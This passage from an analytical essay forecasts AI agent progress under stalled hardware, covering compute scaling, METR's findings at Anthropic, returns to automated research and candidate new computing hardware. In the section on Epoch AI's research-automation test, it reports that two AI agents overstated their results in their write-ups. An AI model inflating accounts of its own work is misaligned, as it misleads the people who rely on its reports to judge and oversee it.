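This is decent evidence for a steady relationship over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it tests only half the model and does not show that algorithms depend on experimental compute. Both families also predate the wide use of reinforcement learning to train agents, which later became central to the dispute over this view. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive either.

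### What slower growth would cost

Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one working month, or 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that would take 24 months, or 47 if compute growth halved. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in late 2026, it would take 12 months, or 24 if compute growth halved.

The same calculation applies if only hardware stalls, which would cut compute growth to 3.4-fold a year. The table also shows the reverse case, in which chips keep improving but developers stop increasing their spending and the length of their runs.

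| What changes | Compute growth per year | Months from 16 to 167 hours, starting from 7-month doublings | Starting from 3.6-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× | 24 | 12 |
| Chips stop improving | 3.4× | 31 | 16 |
| Compute growth halves | 2.2× | 47 | 24 |
| Only chips improve | 1.49× | 96 | 49 |

Even on the view that ties agents' progress most closely to computing power, the end of hardware gains would by itself delay a one-month horizon by only four to seven months, while the end of growth in spending would delay it by three to six years. A hardware stall would cause a longer delay if it also scared off investors.

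Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assume that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

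The delay is longer at 80% because agents reach any given task length later at that standard, so more of the progress toward it falls in the years of slow growth. Longer task lengths are delayed more for the same reason.

The forecast also assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. It therefore describes what happens if spending growth slows while hardware gains continue. If both slowed, the delays would be even longer.

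Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve, which fitted the Llama and Qwen results slightly better and implies that each tenfold increase in compute helps less than the last. With that curve, slower compute growth delayed a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast.

### If compute stopped growing altogether

Suppose that developers replaced worn-out chips but never added to their total. Whitfill and colleagues do not work through this case, but the answer follows from their equations. With E fixed, the equation for algorithms has an exact solution:

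A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

A₀ is the level of algorithms when compute stops growing, g is their growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since. Training compute no longer changes, so the time horizon depends only on A:

Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 + β × g × t)^(γ/β)

The time horizon then grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. It grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. So even this model, which gives compute the largest possible role, predicts a lasting slowdown rather than a stall.

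The severity of the slowdown depends on how fast algorithms improve, on the ratio λ / β, and on λ itself. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ / β. They do not estimate λ.

If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. The time horizon would then take three years to double after the freeze and another 15 to do so again. It would take about 170 years to grow from 16 hours to 167, which in practice is a stall.

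If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the compute, and the difficulty of finding improvements also rises more slowly. The first doubling would take just under two years and the second about four. Agents would reach 167 hours after 21 years.

More researchers would help. In the version of the model that includes staff, if the workforce kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the time horizon would eventually double about every five years, even with fixed compute. But a company that has stopped buying chips would probably not keep hiring at that rate.

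### Why the cost of running agents matters too

Whitfill and colleagues leave inference compute out of their model, although a hardware stall may affect it most directly. In training, a developer can make up for stagnant chips by buying more of them, but a bigger data center does not make each operation cheaper for a customer who wants an agent to do one job. If price-performance stops improving, the cost of a task falls only when better software needs fewer operations or sellers accept lower margins.

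The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the recent progress came from using more compute each time a model runs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but the cost of longer reasoning recurs with every use. Ord has also argued from METR's data that the cost of running agents near the limit of their abilities has been rising along with their time horizons. Some of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from higher spending as well as better models.

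Paying for repeated attempts is one way to get an agent to complete longer tasks. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. A task as long as the agent's time horizon, where it succeeds half the time, then takes two attempts on average. A task three times as long takes eight attempts, each costing about three times as much, so the total cost is about 12 times as high. Retries help only if failures are partly due to chance, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

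Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. In pretraining, the model learns something from every word of a text, but in reinforcement learning an agent may work through a long task and learn only whether it passed. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning therefore yields between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

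Longer tasks make this worse. If an attempt at a ten-hour task uses ten times as much compute as an attempt at a one-hour task, and each still yields one pass or fail, the developer needs ten times the compute to get the same amount of feedback. Time horizons would then depend on compute even if the equation for algorithmic progress were wrong.

The link between computing power and agent progress is probably looser in practice. Developers can reward partial success, models can apply what they learn on short tasks to longer ones, and better models waste fewer attempts. Better algorithms also make any given task cheaper to run over time. Rising costs are therefore a good reason to expect companies to use agents less than the agents' time horizons would allow, but a weaker reason to expect time horizons to stop growing.

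### The speed-up after 2024

The main objection to this view is that agents began to improve faster after 2024, while training compute kept growing at about the same rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require compute to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures by fitting different curves to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's capabilities index and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was one straight line for older models and a second line for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

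The exception was WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A single line fitted its results best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

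Part of the speed-up could be an artifact of how progress is measured. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. An agent can therefore move through that range quickly with little real improvement, and the best models were passing through it in 2024.

But the fast pace continued beyond that range. With its revised tasks, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320. Both models were well beyond it, and the time horizon doubled every 3.7 months between them. The choice of tasks does not explain the speed-up either. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, compared with 89 on the new set, and both are far shorter than seven months.

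### Was reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

A better reply from defenders of the compute view is that reinforcement learning started from a very small base. Suppose it used 1% of a developer's training compute in 2024. The developer could then increase that amount 50-fold a year while total training compute grew fivefold a year. After two years, reinforcement learning would use the entire budget and could then grow no faster than the total.

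On this account, the speed-up was real but temporary. If time horizons double every 3.6 months for two years, they end up about nine times longer than if they had doubled every seven months. The difference equals nearly two extra years of progress at the old pace. Progress should then return to that pace, and some forecasters who reasoned this way expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

The early evidence was mixed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers made that increase, but no very large jump followed.

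By late 2026 the predicted slowdown had not happened. The length of tasks that agents could complete grew from 320 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5, to roughly a working week in about a year, doubling every four months. Kinniment and colleagues still describe progress as rapid, though harder to measure.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast already looks too slow. Without a slowdown in compute, their trend reaches a one-month horizon in 2029, which at seven months per doubling implies a one-week horizon in late 2027 or 2028. Agents reached a one-week horizon in 2026. Their forecast with a slowdown, which delays the one-month horizon by a further seven years, did much worse. If the present pace holds, agents will reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the expected slowdown in compute begins.

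Data from inside Anthropic support the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's findings from eleven weeks at the company. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that October. The earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so progress sped up again when the gains from reinforcement learning were expected to be fading.

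The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. The reply about reinforcement learning could therefore be partly right. The gains from reinforcement learning may have faded while AI's help with research replaced them as the source of faster progress, and a chart of time horizons would not show this change.

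The best recent defense of the compute view is Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Research needs both people to think of ideas and compute to test them. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more compute, and part of the faster progress is then due to the added compute. Once that part is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the faster progress.

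In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling both inputs triples progress, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a log scale. Tripling only labor multiplies progress by about 1.8.

This supports a weaker claim than the original. Compute for research clearly matters, as does the extra inference compute that reasoning models use, and figures for training runs alone would miss a surge in either. But under a formula that gives labor more than half the weight, progress is no longer proportional to compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times faster to double the overall pace, so extra labor is a poor substitute for compute but still contributes to progress.

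Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling of speed from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but still thinks a shortage of compute could hold back progress later. Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year during this period, so its results do not show how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

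## The view that software would keep improving on fixed hardware

Some researchers think a fixed stock of chips would not hold agents back for long. They include Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They argue that once AI does the research, better software provides more research labor, which improves the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could plausibly accelerate and produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, without new chips.

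Critics accept that the loop exists but think it is too weak to sustain itself. The dispute is hard to settle because nearly all the evidence comes from years when companies were also adding chips very quickly.

### How better software adds researchers

The chips that train a model can later run many copies of it. If a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, took 100 days, the chips performed about 6 × 10^19 operations a second. A model that uses 200 billion of its weights at each step needs roughly 400 billion operations to produce one piece of text, so a copy that produces 50 pieces a second needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second. The same chips could therefore run nearly three million copies if they ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, or nearly 300,000 at a tenth of that efficiency.

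If each copy of an AI system could do a researcher's job, a company would have far more researchers than it could ever hire. Forethought therefore expects research to speed up greatly once AI can do all of it. But the speedup would be smaller than the number of researchers suggests, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell made this point in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, warning that such limits could delay rapid progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

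If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, or the same number of copies of a model that would have needed twice the compute before. Either way, the company has roughly twice the research labor, which it can use to look for the next improvement.

Forethought discusses two obstacles to improving software on fixed hardware. First, fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, which raises the separate question of how far labor can replace compute. Second, training each new model can take months, regardless of how many researchers there are. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, if algorithms become four times as efficient, a run of half the length on the same chips still produces a model with twice the effective compute.

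### The returns to research

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r is 1.3, doubling research input yields 1.3 further doublings of efficiency, so the loop speeds up. If r is 0.7, it yields only 0.7 of a doubling, so the loop slows down.

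The equation for algorithms from the compute view can describe this loop too. It needs one change, which is to replace experimental compute with research labor, W:

growth of A ∝ W^λ / A^β

As before, A is the efficiency of algorithms, λ sets how much extra input helps, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ / β. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, W rises in proportion to A, which gives:

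growth of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If β is 1, then λ equals r and the exponent is r − 1. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(r − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. That is about 0.81 times as long if r is 1.3, and about 1.23 times as long if r is 0.7.

The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. Forty doublings multiply efficiency by about 10^12, roughly the most Forethought thinks software could gain.

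| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | Forty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.9 months | 0.9 months | 28 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years | About 8,900 years |

If r is 1.3, the last thirty doublings take only four months in total. Taken literally, the formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so some limit that it leaves out must end the process. If r is 0.7, software never stops improving, but the largest gains are out of reach.

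These numbers depend on β as well as r. If λ is 1 instead, so that twice the labor does twice the work, the factors become 0.85 and 1.35. The dividing line stays at r = 1.

In Whitfill and colleagues' data, doubling agents' time horizon took about 4.6 times the effective compute. Going from 16 hours to one working month would therefore take about 7.5 doublings of software efficiency. On frozen hardware, that would take 25 months with r at 1.3 and 98 months with r at 0.7. Under the compute view, the same step would take 21 to 170 years because extra labor does not help.

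A jump in speed when research is automated would shorten all these times. If AI researchers made the first doubling five times as fast, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 20 months even with r at 0.7. Over the first few doublings, the size of that jump matters more than whether r is above or below 1. An r below 1 rules out runaway progress but still allows several years of fast progress on old chips.

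### How large r might be

Forethought estimated r by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. In image recognition, one of several fields it drew on for the speed of improvement, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, though some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

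From the two results for language models, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubles every six months, a fourfold gain each year. Other researchers have since published estimates of 3.5-fold and sixfold a year. Software does not always improve so dependably. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which close to half of the families had barely improved over several decades.

Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, so that r, the ratio of the two rates, was above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about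 a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for the same ratio with experimental compute as the input.

The result depends heavily on what counts as research input. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, and if people alone produced a fourfold annual gain in efficiency, r would be about 3 (log 4 / log 1.6). But researchers were also getting more compute for experiments. Suppose that compute grew fourfold a year, and that labor and compute have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, as in Tadepalli's formula. Combined input would then have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and r for the combination would be about 1.6. With hardware fixed, only labor could grow, and its share of the returns would be 0.55 × 1.6, or about 0.9.

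The same record of progress therefore implies a runaway loop under one assumption and a fading one under the other. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a November 2025 article for Epoch AI that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and their ranges are much wider than the distance between them, so r is too uncertain to support a confident forecast in either direction.

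### How much room software has to improve

Even with r above 1, the loop would stop when software could not get any better. In the rough research note on physical limits that gave the estimate for chips of any design, Forethought also estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. That is eight years of growth at the recent pace of about 30-fold a year for hardware and software combined.

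Forethought's estimate starts from the human brain and assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 operations a second for some 30 years. It also assumes that GPT-6 would be as large a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, which would put GPT-6's training compute at 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much compute as a person to learn as much, so matching the brain's learning efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude.

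Software could also become more efficient at learning than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on concentrated study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution was also limited to brains made of living cells that fit inside skulls, and it searched for good designs blindly. Davidson and Houlden guessed that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to 9 to 15. Forethought used the midpoint.

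Both steps are weak. The figure of 10^29 FLOP was a guess about a future model and is 200 times the estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 learned as much as a person does, the gap to the brain would be about 2.7 orders of magnitude and the midpoint would fall to just under 10. For the step beyond the brain, a co-author of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explained in a comment that the estimates came from asking people what gains were possible and how large they might be, then having others review the answers. The co-author called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed for.

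The exact amount of headroom makes little difference to whether progress in agents would stall, and matters mainly for how far a runaway loop could go. Even a few orders of magnitude would be enough for years of progress at the recent pace of software improvement. With r at 1.3, the last ten of the forty doublings would take only a few days, while with r at 0.7 they would not come within anyone's lifetime.

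### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, this debate relied mostly on old data about human researchers. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the first detailed outside look at a company where AI already did much of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

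METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, that speed-up means Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

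METR offered two explanations for why the speed-up was only 1.4-fold across all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's trend is the better guide.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust. Seeing the redacted material would not settle everything, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were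 also unsure how to combine it.

The result still surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was just one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, though someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue this.

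Cotra estimates that researchers must work about ten times faster to double the pace of a whole company, and she derives this in three steps. The first is that algorithms have to speed up by more than a factor of two, because they are only one of the two sources of effective compute. Doubling the earlier pace of 30-fold a year means 900-fold a year. If physical compute still supplies only 5-fold, algorithms have to supply 180-fold instead of 6-fold. That is 2.9 times their old pace on a log scale, close to Cotra's own figure of 2.5 to 3.

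Researchers also need experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speed-up. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor needed further, to roughly ten times as much by Cotra's estimate. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

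These numbers suggest that if chips stopped improving and companies stopped buying them, but algorithms kept supplying a 180-fold gain each year, agents would improve about 1.5 times as fast as they did before AI began to help. But Anthropic was adding chips quickly at the time, and nobody knows how much of the algorithmic gain would continue without them.

METR's finding does not show that r is above 1 either. While people still do some of the research, the pace can rise because AI takes over more of their work. That gain ends once AI does all of it. After that, whether the pace keeps rising depends on r. If r were 0.7, progress would begin to slow, though from a very high speed. A doubled pace in 2026 is therefore good evidence that AI labor is useful, but weak evidence that its gains would keep compounding on fixed hardware.

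### The revised AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

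Their main forecast is about when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The loop described by r would begin in full at around the same point. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

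Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of making the forecast:

| What they extended or modeled | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
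| The growing boost to research from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it, and an error there would move several dates together. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their earlier model had been so wrong, so it is hard to know how far to trust the repaired version. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the runs that match it tend to have slower growth.

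The simple extrapolations extend trends from a period of rapid growth in compute, so they do not predict what would happen if compute were frozen. Another method, a small model by Davidson, covers software alone and predicts superintelligence within about a year if a runaway software loop occurs, but whether one would occur is the question in dispute. If the other dates are right, AI would take over research before growth in spending is likely to slow, and the first company to reach that point would already have a very large stock of chips with which to test whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware.

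### The argument that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the fall in solar power prices, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate.

Naam starts from the premise that steady progress in AI has required exponentially more resources. If AI improved at a constant rate while its developers multiplied their staff and chips every year, most of that growth went into offsetting the increasing difficulty of the problems. Developers may therefore need AI that makes researchers faster just to keep the old pace. Naam adds that gains on AI benchmarks translate into much smaller gains in research. Each improvement in AI would then lead to a smaller improvement in the next AI, and the feedback loop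 would fade without outside help.

If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to r, the estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. In the model above, with a first doubling of six months, agents on frozen hardware would then take 43 to 62 years to go from a 16-hour horizon to one working month, which is effectively a stall. Naam expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology has, but with growing resources.

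Naam published this argument in September 2026, five weeks before METR's assessment, and based it partly on the claim that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim no longer holds, at least for Anthropic. The rest of the argument is less affected, because a company that is still adding chips and automating more of its work could speed up even if the loop is weak. But an r of 0.1 or 0.2 is below even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, and would require researchers to have contributed very little to the past decade's software gains compared with compute. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion.

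### What agents can do in research so far

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

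Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

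That weakness matters on fixed hardware because better inference code is one of the most direct ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips. An agent that can watch a training run but cannot make models use less compute saves people time, but it doesn't increase the number of agents the chips can run. The weakness may not last long, though, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

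AI labor also uses computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. With a fixed stock of chips, computing time used to run AI researchers would be unavailable for their experiments. OpenAI faced a milder version of this tradeoff because its spending on compute was tripling each year while its agents improved.

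A test by Epoch AI comes closer to measuring the main skill the loop requires, inventing better methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Agents had to find a new training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments.

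The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique gives. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. In the full report on the test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen answers the title question with a plain "No". Two newer models did better without fully matching the human result, but they already knew of the technique, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent.

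This is a serious objection to the claim that AI was close to replacing researchers in October 2026, but a weaker one to the loop itself. The test covers one technique, and a company can also make progress through many small improvements that no one would call an invention. Anthropic's internal models were ahead of the ones Epoch AI tested.

The agents in this test had a limited budget for experiments, so the result, unlike the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, does not depend on compute growing while they worked. But the test measures a single attempt and cannot show whether a better method would help the next generation of agents find another. To find out, researchers would have to keep the chips fixed, let agents improve the software, and repeat this with the improved agents for several rounds.

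## The view that new kinds of computer would take over from today's chips

The compute view and the software view both assume that hardware has stopped improving. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that such a stop would not last, because computing has already moved on from several kinds of hardware. If Kurzweil is right, a stall in silicon chips would hold agents back only until better hardware replaced those chips.

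At least seven new kinds of computer are candidates to replace today's chips. Several can already run small neural networks, but none runs a leading AI model. Most of the huge gains their developers advertise are projections.

### The argument from past successions

In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil charted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought over the twentieth century. The machines on the chart used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, and growth continued through every change. Kurzweil argued that this happened because improvements get harder to find as a technology nears its limits, which gives companies more reason to pay for alternatives.

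Another change is physically possible, since the Landauer limit is several orders of magnitude beyond what CMOS is likely to reach. Forethought notes that reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could conceivably go beyond that limit.

Demand for AI also gives governments and companies a reason to look for new kinds of computer. Extropic (2026), a startup that builds chips from random circuits, announced a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Jiang (2026) reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* that in June 2026 China opened a laboratory for computing with light, although its director said that fundamental scientific problems remained. These sums are tiny so far. Nvidia takes in $75 million in about an hour and a half, so moving even a small share of AI money to this search would greatly expand it.

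But Kurzweil's pattern rests on only four changes, and the most recent began around 1960. In each, engineers mostly replaced one switch with a better one and could keep the same digital logic. Many of today's candidates do only some of a digital chip's work, or need different software.

### Analog computing in memory

A neural network's arithmetic is mostly multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. An analog in-memory chip does both inside the memory that holds the weights, so the weights never leave it. The chip stores each weight as a memory cell's conductance, meaning how easily current flows through the cell. An input applied as a voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire.

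IBM and Micron built a prototype, described in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), by bonding a logic chip to a wafer of flash memory and setting each memory cell to one of 16 levels of conductance. They loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights onto it and did the remaining, smaller operations in software. On a test with ten kinds of object, the network got 95.96% right, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. With 100 kinds of object, the gap grew from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

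The prototype's main advance is its density of about 5 million weights per square millimeter of logic circuitry, 12 times that of the densest earlier chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison. A model with a trillion weights would still need about 200,000 square millimeters, or some 250 of the largest chips that factories can print. The flash cells take up only a twentieth of that area, so smaller logic circuits would reduce it a lot.

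The prototype's measured efficiency is less impressive, at 4.2 trillion operations per joule with weights accurate to 3 to 4 bits. The earlier analog chips in the comparison reach 5 to 21 trillion. Forethought puts current digital chips at about 10 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so the best analog result is only about twice as efficient, before counting the rest of the system. Narayanan and colleagues expect to save space by removing circuits they needed only for the prototype.

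Flash memory also suits running finished models much better than training them. Training changes nearly every weight at every step, but to change weights in flash, engineers must erase a whole block and then reprogram it cell by cell. For large language models, much of the work still relies on simulation. *ROMER* (2026), for example, uses a simulated noise model to study how language models would cope with analog errors.

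### Computing with light

A photonic processor uses light to multiply numbers. A common design splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. The delay determines how much they reinforce or cancel each other, so engineers can adjust it to set the number by which the device multiplies its input. A grid of these devices multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights as the light passes through. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that this takes 200 picoseconds, less than one tick of an ordinary processor's clock.

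Lightmatter, a US company, described the most complete photonic processor in *Nature* in April 2025. It combines about a million optical components with 50 billion transistors. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, or about 60% of the H100's figure. The comparison is rough because Lightmatter's number format saves work by sharing one scale factor among a block of numbers.

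The processor ran small models. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists an accuracy of 83.2% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones with BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million weights. The processor also generated text with a small model trained on Shakespeare and played Atari games.

Other photonic designs have higher reported speed or efficiency. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports a device that performs four times as many operations per second as Lightmatter's, but its tests were recognizing handwritten digits and detecting network attacks. *SKYLIGHT* (2026) reports 23.7 trillion operations per joule for a design that exists only as a model.

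The German company Q.ANT has gone further toward real use. In June 2026 it ran an image-generating model on its hardware, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. In November it paired its newest processor with an AMD GPU to run a large language model. An optical operation replaced one attention layer, a part of the model that relates the words of a text to one another. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* describes lower energy use only as a possibility. Q.ANT plans to sell systems with the new processor in the second half of 2027.

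Lightmatter itself now concentrates on optical links between chips. It describes connecting millions of chips as today's problem and its photonic processor as research for the future.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain in two ways. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and in many designs an artificial neuron stays idle until incoming pulses, called spikes, push its stored charge over a threshold. It then sends its own spike. These chips save the most energy when little is happening, such as when a camera is pointed at an empty room.

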